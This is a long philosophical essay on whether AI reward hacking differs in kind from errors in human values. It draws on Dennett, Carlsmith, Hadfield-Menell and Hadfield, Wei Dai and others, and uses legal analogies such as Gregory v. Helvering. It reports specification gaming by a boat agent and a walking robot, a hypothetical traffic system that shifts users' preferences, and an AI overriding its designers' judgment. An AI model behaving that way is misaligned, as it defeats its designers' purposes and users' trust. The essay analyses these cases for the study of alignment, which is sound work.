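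There is no document we can consult to learn what a naturally selected trait is for. When a frog snaps at a lead pellet, we can say either that its eye wrongly signalled a fly, or that its eye correctly signalled a dark moving patch and the mistake came later. Dennett holds that if both interpretations are well supported, no deeper fact makes one of them correct. He says the same about people's thoughts. For example, if a tribe has only ever met one explosive marsh gas, methane, and calls it "glug", there may be no fact about whether they are mistaken when they call acetylene "glug" too.

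This would also apply to designers. If two purposes fit everything the people who wrote an airline's rule thought and did, they didn't secretly mean one of them. Dennett reaches this result without Kripke's sceptical argument, and his view is much less drastic because it makes meaning indeterminate only where good interpretations fit equally well.

Dennett also denies that a designer's clear statement always settles what a thing is for. Someone may set out to make a pocket watch and produce a useless watch that is a superb paperweight. Dennett thinks we often do better to look at what an object is good at. This advice is doubtful for trained agents. OpenAI's boat agent was excellent at hitting targets in a lagoon, but nobody would conclude that hitting them was its purpose.

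### Purposes of our own

Many philosophers reject Dennett's comparison. Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains and Programs*, argues that intentionality comes from the causal powers of the brain, and that running a program is never enough to produce it. For example, a person could follow a program's rules for answering questions in Chinese without understanding any Chinese. Searle concludes that a machine with real intentionality would need causal powers equal to the brain's. On this view, it doesn't matter how brains came about. But Klawitter, in *Intentionality of perception*, explains that Searle treats the intentionality of speech acts as derived from the mind's. A written reward would presumably get its meaning from its designers' thoughts in a similar way.

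Jerry Fodor agrees that thoughts come first, but tries to explain, without appealing to evolution, how a thought can be wrong. Suppose someone mistakes a cow for a horse and thinks "horse". Fodor argues that cows can cause this thought only because it is already connected with horses, while horses would cause it even if nobody ever mistook a cow for one. Dennett replies that we still can't tell whether the thought means "horse" or "horse or something that looks like a horse".

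Fred Dretske allows that a machine could acquire original intentionality by learning from its surroundings, though it would have none when new. The sleeper's robot might then have purposes of its own after a few years, and so might an agent trained by reinforcement learning. Fodor objects that Dretske needs a sharp line between the training period, which fixes what a state means, and the later period, when the state can be wrong. Dennett adds that if learning can give a state its meaning within one lifetime, natural selection should be able to do the same over many. A newly hatched cuckoo rolls the other eggs out of the nest without having learned to, and its behaviour clearly has a purpose.

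A parallel dispute concerns whether machines can act. *Machine Intentions* (Berkich, 2018) examines Lynne Rudder Baker's 1981 argument that computers can't, because forming an intention requires thinking of oneself as "I". If she is right, a robot's actions only extend its designer's. Berkich replies that a caveman escaping a sabre-toothed tiger would lose time if he had to think "I shall climb this tree" before climbing it. If people can form intentions without such thoughts, a robot's lack of them doesn't prove that all its purposes belong to someone else.

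Burgess raises a different difficulty by pointing out that "function" can mean either an activity or a purpose. An artificial heart's purpose is to pump blood, because its inventor designed it for that. A natural heart also pumps blood, and animals that circulate fluids efficiently tend to survive better than those that don't. But if no one designed it, Burgess argues, it has an activity and no purpose. We could not then inherit purposes from natural selection. Dennett could answer that hearts spread because they pump blood, not because they beat with a pleasant rhythm. That is true, but Burgess can accept it as a fact about what caused hearts to spread.

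Whether Dennett or Searle is right may not matter for the regress of justification. If Dennett is right, people who use contraception are going against what natural selection favoured. Few of us would call this a mistake, though, and Dennett agrees that we can ignore our genes' interests and choose other goals. If Searle is right, our purposes are our own, but they could still be bad. Evolution helps explain why people have the values they do, but it doesn't provide a standard for judging those values. Likewise, we compare a system with its designers' intention because they built it, but that doesn't show that a bad intention should prevail.

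### Desires about desires

If the origin of our purposes doesn't give them authority, perhaps our attitudes towards them do. In "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971), Harry Frankfurt observes that people have desires about their own desires. Two addicts may both want a drug, but one of them also wants not to be moved by that desire. When that addict takes the drug, he acts on a desire he doesn't accept as his own.

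Frankfurt's theory would explain how designers can be wrong about what they want. The designer of a video app might keep adjusting it to increase viewing time because rising figures excite her, but wish she cared more about whether people enjoyed the videos. The theory would give more weight to that wish.

In "Free Agency" (1975), Gary Watson objects that a desire about a desire is still only a desire. It adds one more competing desire to a conflict, and its higher order alone gives it no authority over the others. The theory also seems to give the wrong answer in some cases. Suppose a kind man wishes he were more ruthless because his friends admire ruthlessness. His kindness seems to reflect what he really stands for better than his wish to be rid of it does.

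We can also ask whether he wants to have that wish, and so on without end. Frankfurt says a person can stop the series by committing decisively to a desire. In a 1987 essay, "Identification and Wholeheartedness", he compares this to checking a sum and stopping once confident that further checks would give the same result. But each check of a sum is evidence about its correct answer. If there is nothing a desire ought to match, further checks can only show that the person still has it.

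Watson distinguishes what people want from what they value. A squash player who is losing badly may want to hit his opponent in the face with the racket without seeing anything good in doing so. This distinction seems right, and it allows a person's ordinary wants to be judged by their own values, but it doesn't explain what would make those values correct.

### What one would want after ideal reflection

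A more ambitious proposal is that something is valuable for a person if, and because, that person would favour it after some ideal process of reflection. The process is supposed to make the thing valuable for them, rather than detect a value it already had. In "On the Limits of Idealized Values" (2021), Joe Carlsmith formulates this view and explains why he has become less confident in it.

The view handles some mistakes well. Carlsmith imagines Alfred, who wants his puppy to be happy but doesn't know that it is an unconscious robot. If he knew, he would stop caring about its happiness. This case is easy because Alfred already has a clear goal and is wrong only about whether he is achieving it.

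It is harder to say what ideal reflection should do to the goals themselves. Suppose a novel contains no falsehoods or errors of logic but regularly turns altruists into egoists. An altruist may regard it as brainwashing before reading it and as a revelation afterwards. We need to know whether ideal reflection includes reading the novel, and there is no independent truth about value that we could use to decide.

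Requiring full information doesn't solve the problem. No human brain could hold all the relevant facts, so Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. This being wants to fill the world with patterns of light bouncing between tiny machines, for reasons Carlsmith can't understand, and says a world of happy puppies would be a terrible mistake. It might be right about what is valuable for him, or its values might have become alien to his. Two equally well-informed versions of the same person could also end up with different values because they learned things in a different order.

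Carlsmith considers three ways of choosing the process, one of which is to choose it without consulting the person's attitudes. But requiring vivid imagination or calm involves value judgements that need their own support. Edelman and colleagues find the same difficulty with "laundered" preferences, which economists and philosophers try to correct for bias, because someone has to decide which conditions distort a choice and the preferences themselves don't settle that.

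We could instead use the person's present views about how to reflect, but these may conflict or be mistaken. Or we could use the views the person would have after reflecting well, but this is circular, because we would first need to know what counts as reflecting well. The person's later approval isn't enough to settle that, since someone brainwashed into wanting only paperclips might sincerely approve of the brainwashing.

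The different processes might converge, at least on some questions. Carlsmith is confident that none of his plausible idealized selves would devote his resources to eating bricks, so doing that would be a mistake for him even if they disagreed about much else. The test for a definite hack similarly requires every admissible interpretation to agree. Ideal reflection therefore provides a standard for judging people's present values where the plausible idealizations agree.

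Carlsmith thinks that when a person's idealized selves disagree, the person has to choose between them, and that the choice partly creates the person's values. He also says that agreement wouldn't bind him, since he could reject his idealized selves if they all turned out to be like Voldemort. That seems reasonable in that case, but it means that the authority of ideal reflection depends on a person's willingness to accept it.

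### Standards that nobody measures

Perhaps it is a mistake to ask what standard the most basic values must meet. In section 50 of *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein writes that we can't say of the standard metre in Paris either that it is one metre long or that it isn't. The bar is special only because people measure other things by comparing them with it. If basic human values have a similar role in judging rewards and intentions, asking whether they are correct may be like measuring the bar against itself.

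Kripke disagreed with Wittgenstein about the standard metre bar. In *Naming and Necessity*, he argues that the bar has a length, and that this length might have been different if someone had heated it. On this account, people who use the bar to fix the length called a "metre" can still say sensible things about how long the bar is.

The history of the metre also complicates the comparison. In the 1790s, French scientists meant a metre to be one ten-millionth of the distance from the North Pole to the equator. Their calculations were slightly off, so the platinum bar they produced in 1799 as a proxy for that length was about 0.2 millimetres too short. People kept the bar anyway, and the later international standard copied its length.

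In 1960, scientists replaced the metal bar that defined the metre with a definition based on a wavelength of light. They could object that a single piece of metal was a poor basis for precise measurement around the world, but not that the bar was the wrong length, because its length defined the metre. We might criticise basic values in the same way, for serving their purpose badly, but we would first have to know what that purpose was and why it mattered.

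Human values differ from the standard metre in that there is only one standard metre at a time, while billions of people have different values. If each person's values are a separate standard, then two people who disagree about cruelty are no more in conflict than two people who measure in metres and feet, which is hard to believe. People also seem to ask sensible questions about their own deepest values, as when someone brought up to prize honour above everything wonders whether it is worth dying for in a duel. The comparison with the metre implies that there is no further standard for judging human values, and that this lack is harmless.

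### Reasoning that relies on itself

A standard can be examined even if nothing lies outside it. In *Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky considers how we can justify our basic methods of reasoning. We expect the sun to rise tomorrow because it always has, but this assumes that the future will be like the past. If we defend that assumption by saying it has worked so far, we are using it again.

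Yudkowsky shows with an example that evidence can't do all the work. Suppose that someone draws nine balls from an urn, and three are red and six are white. If they began by treating every possible chance of drawing red as equally likely, the probability that the next ball is red is

$$\frac{3+1}{9+2} = \frac{4}{11}.$$

If they began by assuming that the urn held ten balls of each colour, and they haven't put any back, seven of the remaining eleven are red, so the probability is $7/11$. Whether the same draws make red more or less likely than white therefore depends on the starting assumption. Yudkowsky even imagines minds that expect whatever has happened often to stop happening. Although this rule never works, they could cite its past failures as a reason to keep using it.

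His reply is that we have to examine our reasoning with the reasoning we have. No argument would persuade a rock, but we can still find faults in our reasoning this way, correct them, and look again with the improved methods. He distinguishes this from trusting a sheet of paper that says everything on it is true and a helium atom has a mass of 20 grams. We have no idea how the claim about helium could have come to be accurate, but we have some idea how brains came to be fairly reliable, because natural selection would have eliminated animals whose expectations were always wrong.

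The essay is about beliefs, but people can examine their values in a similar way. Someone may use a sense of fairness to criticise their loyalty to friends, and then decide that an ideal of fairness with no room for friendship is too strict. John Rawls called the result of this mutual adjustment reflective equilibrium. The process doesn't require any value to be beyond criticism, since people can test each one against the others and against the facts.

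However, Yudkowsky's story about natural selection gives much less support to values than to beliefs. An animal that was wrong about where the tigers were would soon be eaten, so selection favoured roughly accurate beliefs. It favoured values that led to surviving offspring, whether or not they were good. A mind that expects the sun not to rise will also be surprised every morning, while a consistently cruel person may never meet anything that counts as a failure by cruel standards, and could still approve of those standards after long reflection.

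### Norms that complete a contract

Other people can object to what the cruel person wants, even if that person wouldn't object on reflection. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, look to shared norms and institutions to supply what designers leave out. They compare a reward function to a contract. An ideal contract would specify what each side should do in every possible situation, but nobody can write one. People can't foresee everything, writing down even what they can foresee would take too much work, and some things are impossible to describe or check.

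Their example is a contract to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. It looks complete, but the parties don't mean that the buyer must pay for rotten peas, or that the seller must deliver after a hurricane has destroyed the crop. Law and custom can supply the missing terms. People sometimes leave a contract incomplete on purpose, because they expect to renegotiate or think a judge will have better information later.

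Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that rewards are incomplete for similar reasons, and that this is normal and largely unavoidable. *Law Informs Code* (2022) points out that training never covers every situation a system will meet. Designers should therefore build systems that can draw on the norms around them. According to *Learning from Learning Machines* (2020), this means a system should count it against an action if human communities consider that action wrongful.

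The comparison is inexact because a seller has interests of his own and needs a reason to keep his side of the bargain, while designers intend an AI system to have no goals except theirs. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield reply that once the written reward differs from what the designers want, the system and its designers are in effect opponents anyway.

If norms fill the gaps in a reward function as they do in a contract, designers don't have the final say about what their system should do. A seller can't escape the implied term against selling rotten peas by proving that he privately meant to sell them. A designer who doesn't care whether a delivery robot knocks people over can't make that acceptable by saying so. Shared norms therefore provide a standard outside each person for judging that person's intentions and values.

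But norms can be bad. For centuries, courts in many countries enforced contracts for the sale of human beings. Gabriel warns that oppressive practices can have wide support within a society, and different societies have different norms. Adding up what individuals want doesn't avoid the problem either. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield note that any coherent measure of social welfare requires collective judgements about which values to pursue, so it will go against some people's values.

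Gabriel proposes looking for principles that are fair to people who disagree. These might be principles that different traditions accept for different reasons, as many accept human rights. They might instead be principles that people would choose if they didn't know their own place in society or their own moral beliefs, or people might settle them by discussion and voting. These are good suggestions for deciding how AI should behave, but they assume that people are free and equal, and someone who rejects that assumption will see no reason to accept a procedure based on it.

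### Moral facts

Moral realists would say that such a person is wrong. They hold that some things are good or bad regardless of what anyone thinks. If so, even a value that everyone shares could be mistaken.

Changes in attitudes to slavery seem to support this view. Edelman and colleagues complain that if we record only people's preferences, the rejection of slavery looks like an arbitrary change of taste. Most of us think it corrected a terrible mistake, and realism explains this easily. But we can explain part of the mistake without realism, because many defenders of slavery held false beliefs about the people they enslaved and refused to extend to them the principles they applied to themselves.

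J. L. Mackie objected that facts that in themselves gave everyone a reason to act would be unlike anything else we know of. Sharon Street argued in 2006 that if natural selection shaped our values according to what helped our ancestors reproduce, it would be a remarkable coincidence for those values to match independent moral facts as well. Realists can reply that we use reason to correct what evolution gave us, as we do in mathematics. However, people with the same training often disagree in ethics, whereas in mathematics they usually reach the same answer.

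Christine Korsgaard objects instead that realists end the regress by insisting that it has ended. When someone asks why they should do what is right, realists answer that it is a fact that they should. A realist may fairly say that no further answer is possible, since anyone who really accepts that they should do something has already accepted a reason to do it. But this doesn't help someone who doubts that there is such a fact.

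Gabriel thinks designers can largely set aside the debate over whether there are moral facts, because in practice they can align AI only with people's beliefs about value. Even someone who had found the true moral theory couldn't expect to convince everyone else by evidence and argument. This is good practical advice, but the debate still affects what can count as a mistake. If there are moral facts, a system could do exactly what its designers, users and whole society intended, and all of them could be wrong.

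## Whether the contrast between AI error and human error survives

The doubts about designers' intentions combine into an argument against the asymmetry claim, on which AI systems can be mistaken by an outside standard and human values can't:

1. An AI system's behaviour is an error only relative to what its designers intended.
2. Designers' intentions are often indeterminate.
3. Where a standard is indeterminate, there is no fact about whether something fails to meet it.
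4. Where designers' intentions are determinate, human values and practices make them so, and these have nothing further behind them.

So AI error and human error differ at most in degree.

The first three premises are meant to show that many accusations of reward hacking are neither true nor false. According to the fourth, the remaining accusations depend on values that are no better supported than anyone else's. Every premise has some truth in it, but the first is too narrow, and the conclusion doesn't follow from the fourth.

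### Wrong by law, by harm or by the user's purpose

Suppose a bank trains a trading agent to move prices in the bank's favour by placing large orders and cancelling them before anyone can accept. The agent does exactly what its designers want, so according to the first premise nothing has gone wrong, even though the US Congress banned this practice, called spoofing, in 2010.

Users have purposes too, so someone who asks a company's assistant to cancel a subscription can complain if it talks them out of it, even if the company trained it to do that. Behaviour can also be wrong because of the harm it does. *Intent alignment without moral alignment*, a forum essay, argues that this matters more as technology becomes more powerful. An ordinary person who hasn't solved moral philosophy can do limited damage, but President Truman hadn't solved it either when he decided whether to drop the atomic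 bombs. A small moral error in the goal of a very powerful AI could lead to an atrocity even if the AI followed its users' intentions perfectly.

In *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, Dale and Saad (2024) distinguish between the goal designers specify, the goal they intend and the correct goal. The first premise allows for a gap between the specified and intended goals, but not between the intended and correct goals.

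A defender of the premise can answer that these are people's errors, since the trading agent works properly and the bank broke the law. The defender can also widen the premise, so that behaviour is an error only relative to some standard that people have set, such as a law or a user's purpose. Calling a broken arm a wrong, for example, requires a value judgement, even though the break itself is a physical fact.

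This answer works unless there are moral facts. But the wider premise weakens the rest of the argument, because one standard often settles a question that another leaves open. For example, the developers of a coding agent that deletes a user's photographs to free up disk space may never have thought about photographs, but the user certainly wanted to keep them.

### How many cases are unsettled

Nobody knows how often designers' intentions fail to settle a case. Published examples are a poor guide because people tend to report striking ones. Krakovna and colleagues had collected around 60 by 2020. In one, the designer wanted a simulated robot to learn to walk, but it hooked its legs together and slid along the ground, which nobody would call walking. Testing how often judges agree doesn't give a rate either, because agreement depends heavily on what their instructions settle in advance.

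The word "often" is also ambiguous, because it can mean a large number of cases or a large share of them. Suppose 1% of the tasks people give an assistant raise a question its designers haven't settled. If it handles ten million tasks a day, such questions will come up 100,000 times a day. That is often by any ordinary measure, but the other 99% of tasks would be unaffected. Showing that AI error is indefinite in general would require a large share of cases.

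The best reply is that the share of cases that designers' intent doesn't settle will grow. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a very good learning algorithm may find an intricate solution that a poorer one would miss, and that this solution may be very different from the intended one. Designers mostly settle questions about situations they know, so more capable systems will probably reach more situations where the designers' intent is unsettled. However, that intent can be clear even when a solution is strange. If an agent found an extremely intricate way to empty its users' bank accounts, its designers would clearly not have wanted that.

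### Clear cases beside unclear ones

The third premise is hard to fault, but it applies only to unsettled cases, not to definite hacks, which are worse under every admissible interpretation of what the designers wanted.

Even in an unsettled case, a system may make a definite error of another kind. Suppose a builder's plans don't show whether to keep an old garden wall, and the client has never thought about it. There may be no fact about whether knocking it down goes against the client's wishes. But the client would certainly have wanted the builder to ask first, so a builder who knocks it down without asking has made a mistake. An AI agent that takes an irreversible step without checking can be wrong in the same way, at least if it can recognise that the question is open, as many language models can and the boat agent in the lagoon couldn't.

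A defender of the argument can accept all of this and reply that people make clear errors too, such as devoting their lives to eating bricks. If both AI systems and people make some clear errors and face some unsettled questions, the difference between them may still be one of degree. This reply is a good one, and it means any difference in kind has to come from the standard itself, which is the subject of the fourth premise.

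### A standard that belongs to someone else

The rules of chess depend only on people's willingness to play by them, but a player who moves a bishop along a row has still made an illegal move. The fourth premise could therefore be true without supporting the conclusion. Even if designers' intentions depend on values that have no further support, an AI system can still fail to do what its designers intended.

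The designers are also separate from the system. OpenAI's researchers could watch their boat circle, object to it and change the reward. When a person's deepest values have odd results, there may be nobody in that position. Other people may object, but the person needn't accept their values as the standard for his or her own. This is a difference in kind, but it concerns who holds the standard, not how well supported the standard is.

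Asking the designers or users is a weaker safeguard if the system influences their answers. Krakovna and colleagues imagine a system that directs traffic and is rewarded when its users are satisfied. It could earn that reward by giving good directions or by nudging users towards destinations that are easier to reach. The researchers see no clear line between satisfying people's preferences and changing them. If the system has shaped what its users want, their approval is weak evidence that it served them well.

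Wei Dai raises a different problem in *A conflict between AI alignment and philosophical competence* (2025). No theory about the nature of values is generally accepted, so an AI that reasoned well about philosophy ought to be unsure which is true. It could not be certain, then, that it should follow people's wishes. If there are moral facts, for example, it should presumably follow those when they conflict with what people want. The people who correct it may also be wrong about very important matters. One reader suggests dividing the work, so that some systems do philosophical research, others plan on people's behalf, and others only carry out instructions, but isn't sure that this would remove the conflict.

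These are serious problems for anyone who wants human correction to keep AI safe, but they don't make the system's standard its own. Manipulated users are still separate from the system, and other people may notice the manipulation. An AI that decided its designers were wrong would be like an employee who thinks a company policy is wrong. The employee may be right, but an employee who ignores the policy still fails to comply with it.

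### People who game other people's rules

People spend much of their lives under standards set by others, and they game them too. Krakovna and colleagues mention students who copy their homework to get the mark without learning the material. Amodei and colleagues worry that a robot rewarded for cleaning up messes might make new ones, and a human cleaner would have the same incentive if paid for each spill cleaned up. At the American bank Wells Fargo, where managers set high sales targets, staff opened accounts that customers hadn't asked for. In 2016 regulators estimated that there might be around two million of these accounts.

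An American tax case shows how close the parallel can be. In 1928 Evelyn Gregory owned a company that held valuable shares in another business, and she wanted to sell those shares and keep the money. If her company had given her the shares, she would have owed tax on their full value as a dividend. But Congress had made an exception. When a company moved assets into a new company as part of a reorganisation, its shareholders could receive the new company's shares without paying tax at that point.

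On 18 September, Gregory set up a new company called Averill. Three days later her old company transferred the shares to Averill, and Averill issued its own shares to her. On 24 September she dissolved Averill, took the shares and sold them for $133,333. She reported a gain of only

$$\$133{,}333 - \$57{,}325 = \$76{,}008,$$

where the amount she subtracted was the part of her original investment that she assigned to these shares. She also treated this as a capital gain, which carried a lower rate of tax than a large dividend. Averill had existed for six days and had never done any other business.

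The Board of Tax Appeals ruled for Gregory, reasoning that Congress had drafted the law so carefully that the Board should apply it as written. An appeals court disagreed. Judge Learned Hand accepted that each step fitted the words of the exception, but wrote that a sentence can mean more than its separate words, "as a melody is more than the notes". Congress had made the exception for companies rearranging a business, and Gregory wasn't rearranging one. The Supreme Court agreed with Hand in 1935.

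Probably no member of Congress had imagined a company like Averill. The courts could still deny it the exception, because no plausible purpose of the exception covered a company that existed only to avoid tax. If Averill had run a small business for a year, and Gregory had wanted both the business and the tax saving, it would have been much less clear whether the exception applied. Congress also changed the rule, as designers change a faulty reward, by removing the exception for this kind of transaction in 1934 and restoring it with tighter conditions in 1951.

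Concluding that Gregory owed the tax did not require deciding whether her deepest values were mistaken. She was acting under a standard set by Congress, much as the boat agent acted under a standard set by its designers. The asymmetry claim compares AI systems in this position with people who are choosing their own ultimate values, so part of the contrast comes from the difference in roles. People occupy both roles, since members of Congress pay the taxes they vote for. Today's AI systems nearly always act under someone else's standard, but this results from how people build and use them, and it could change.

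A taxpayer still differs from an AI agent. Hand also wrote that people may arrange their affairs to keep their taxes as low as possible, and that they have no patriotic duty to pay more. Taxpayers have interests of their own, which the law lets them pursue up to a limit. Designers don't usually give an assistant the same freedom, because they want it to serve their purpose and not to look for the easiest way to satisfy their words. Using a gap in the rules may therefore be legitimate for a taxpayer but a fault in an AI system. Gregory could also vote for the people who wrote the tax law, while the boat agent had no say in what its designers wanted.

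### What follows if the two kinds of error are alike

If AI error and human error are alike, it might be because AI error is less objective than it seemed or human values can be mistaken too. The likeness alone doesn't tell us which. Dai (2025), in *Please, Don't Roll Your Own Metaethics*, quotes the saying that "one man's modus ponens is another man's modus tollens". Suppose we accept that if AI systems can be objectively mistaken, human values can be too. Someone sure that the boat went wrong will conclude that human values can go wrong, while someone sure that they can't will conclude that the boat made no objective error.

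We have much better reason to think the boat went wrong than to accept any general theory of values that implies it made no error. A weaker version of the view is more plausible. It holds that verdicts about AI error depend on what people want, and that some cases have no settled verdict. This doesn't make the verdicts mere opinions. Gregory's tax bill similarly depended on what Congress had done, but not on whether she agreed with it.

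The likeness doesn't prove that human values can be mistaken, either. The boat failed by its designers' standard, and nobody disputes that one person's values can likewise fail by someone else's. The disputed question is whether people's values can be wrong in a way that gives those people a reason to change them.

We might try to rule this out by defining "good" as whatever humans value. Wentworth (2025), in *Human Values ≠ Goodness*, objects that we can't choose the meanings of common words, and that people don't use "goodness" and "human values" to mean the same thing. This seems right, since people can value something and still ask whether it is good. But that question can make sense even if the answer is always yes.

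### Dai on moral and philosophical error

In a comment on *Reminder morality is unsolved*, Dai argues that human values can go badly wrong. Dai criticises AI researchers who assume that people can't be wrong about their own values, and who conclude that an AI can safely give people more power to pursue them. Dai thinks that much of human morality comes from competition for status, which can exaggerate an accidental feature of a society's values. To the people involved, this feels like moral progress. Dai's example is filial piety in China, the duty to honour one's parents. It became more and more extreme, until people held someone up as a moral model for cutting off a piece of their own flesh to make a medicinal broth for a sick parent.

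Part of this was a factual mistake about medicine. But people also admired the sacrifice itself, and it is harder to say why that was a mistake. Dai asks what the "real values" of such people are, if ordinary social life can change their values so much and they have no interest in examining them. Dai thinks that if AI gave them enormous power, the result could be as catastrophic as a takeover by a misaligned AI, because essentially random values would shape the future in both cases.

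One reader replies that morality is "under-defined" rather than unsolved, meaning that there may be no single correct result for moral reflection to reach. But the reader agrees that some ways of reflecting are clearly bad, and shares Dai's practical worry. So if competing for status is a bad way to form values, people who formed theirs this way have a reason to re-examine them, even if several results would have been acceptable.

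New situations may also lead people into philosophical errors. Dai imagines a future computer game that has accidentally evolved creatures that seem to be sentient. The player has to decide whether it is all right to switch the game off, and whether it matters if the game is saved first, if the saved game is never resumed, or if identical creatures are living in other copies. Leaving the game running forever isn't a safe answer either, because it might use resources that could do more good elsewhere. Knowing more facts might not settle the question, although some people say a lack of facts is why they would be uncertain in such cases. The player could know every line of the program and still not know whether deleting the saved game would be like killing someone.

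Dai also doubts that we would notice these errors. As an intern, Dai quickly broke a random number generator that a colleague had invented and wanted to use in a product. Cryptographers learn from experiences like this not to trust their own inventions. Philosophers rarely face such a decisive test, because people can defend almost any theory by accepting its strange consequences. One critic replies that cryptographers can fall back on well-tested methods, while nobody has an equally well-tested theory about the nature of morality. Dai suggests looking for AI designs that would turn out acceptably under every plausible theory, which is sensible if such designs exist. However, we can't conclude from an argument against confidence that human values are ever mistaken, since the theory that they can't be might be true.

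Other writers also worry about giving present values too much power. An essay from Forethought, a research organisation, warns that AI systems could lock in the moral beliefs of 21st-century humans, and favours handing control to systems that would work out carefully what is best. Althaus, in *David Althaus's Shortform*, doubts that even long reflection would correct everyone, because malevolent people and ideological fanatics might keep their values. Fanatics might also use AI to make the world fit their beliefs. If fanatics did keep their values, only other people's values or moral facts could show that they were wrong.

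### Evolutionary debunking

Dale and Saad examine a more general reason to distrust human values. Suppose you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, and then learn that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. You no longer have a good reason to hold the belief, because the pill would have produced it whether or not it was true. The belief could still be true, and in fact one species of baobab does grow wild in Australia. Evolutionary debunking arguments, such as Sharon Street's, treat natural selection like the pill and conclude that we aren't justified in holding our values.

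The most ambitious argument that Dale and Saad discuss concludes that all our values are deeply mistaken and that we can't repair them. If so, nobody could know what values to give an AI. Telling the AI to follow the true moral theory wouldn't avoid the problem, because our judgement that it should do so would be open to the same doubt.

Dale and Saad don't defend this argument, and they stress that debunking arguments are very controversial. Some philosophers object that the same reasoning would discredit too many of our other beliefs. It may also be more reasonable to reject an argument than to give up many of our beliefs because of it. The pill example also supports a weaker conclusion than that of the ambitious argument, because a belief without good support may still be true. We would need a further reason to think that our values are wrong, such as that evolution is unlikely to have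 made them right by luck.

One can escape the argument by denying that moral truth is independent of us. Constructivists hold that moral facts are whatever a certain procedure would produce from people's own moral attitudes. If evolution had given us different attitudes, the moral facts would have been different too, so there is no coincidence to explain. Dale and Saad reply that this doesn't protect every value. Suppose someone believes that wasting food is always wrong, but the procedure, given full information about how evolution produced this belief, would rule it out. That person is mistaken by a standard built from human attitudes. This result is useful to anyone who thinks human values can be wrong but doubts that there are independent moral facts. The reply still depends on choosing the right procedure, and that choice is hard to justify within theories of ideal reflection.

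Narrower debunking arguments are more convincing, because they leave us with other values to rely on. Dale and Saad suppose that people turn out to be biased against digital minds. If the bias exists only because of the kinds of cooperation that were possible for our ancestors, it gives us no reason to ignore what digital minds want. Someone who cares about fairness could accept this argument and change their view, much as a designer might correct a reward after learning why it produces the wrong behaviour.

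This method needs careful handling. Dale and Saad give the example of an AI that learns to reject prejudice against other species because that prejudice comes from human tribalism. The AI might then also reject the special importance of friends and family, which may have the same origin. Most of us would want to keep that value and give up the prejudice. The evolutionary explanation gives us no reason to treat them differently, so we have to rely on our other values to decide which is the mistake.
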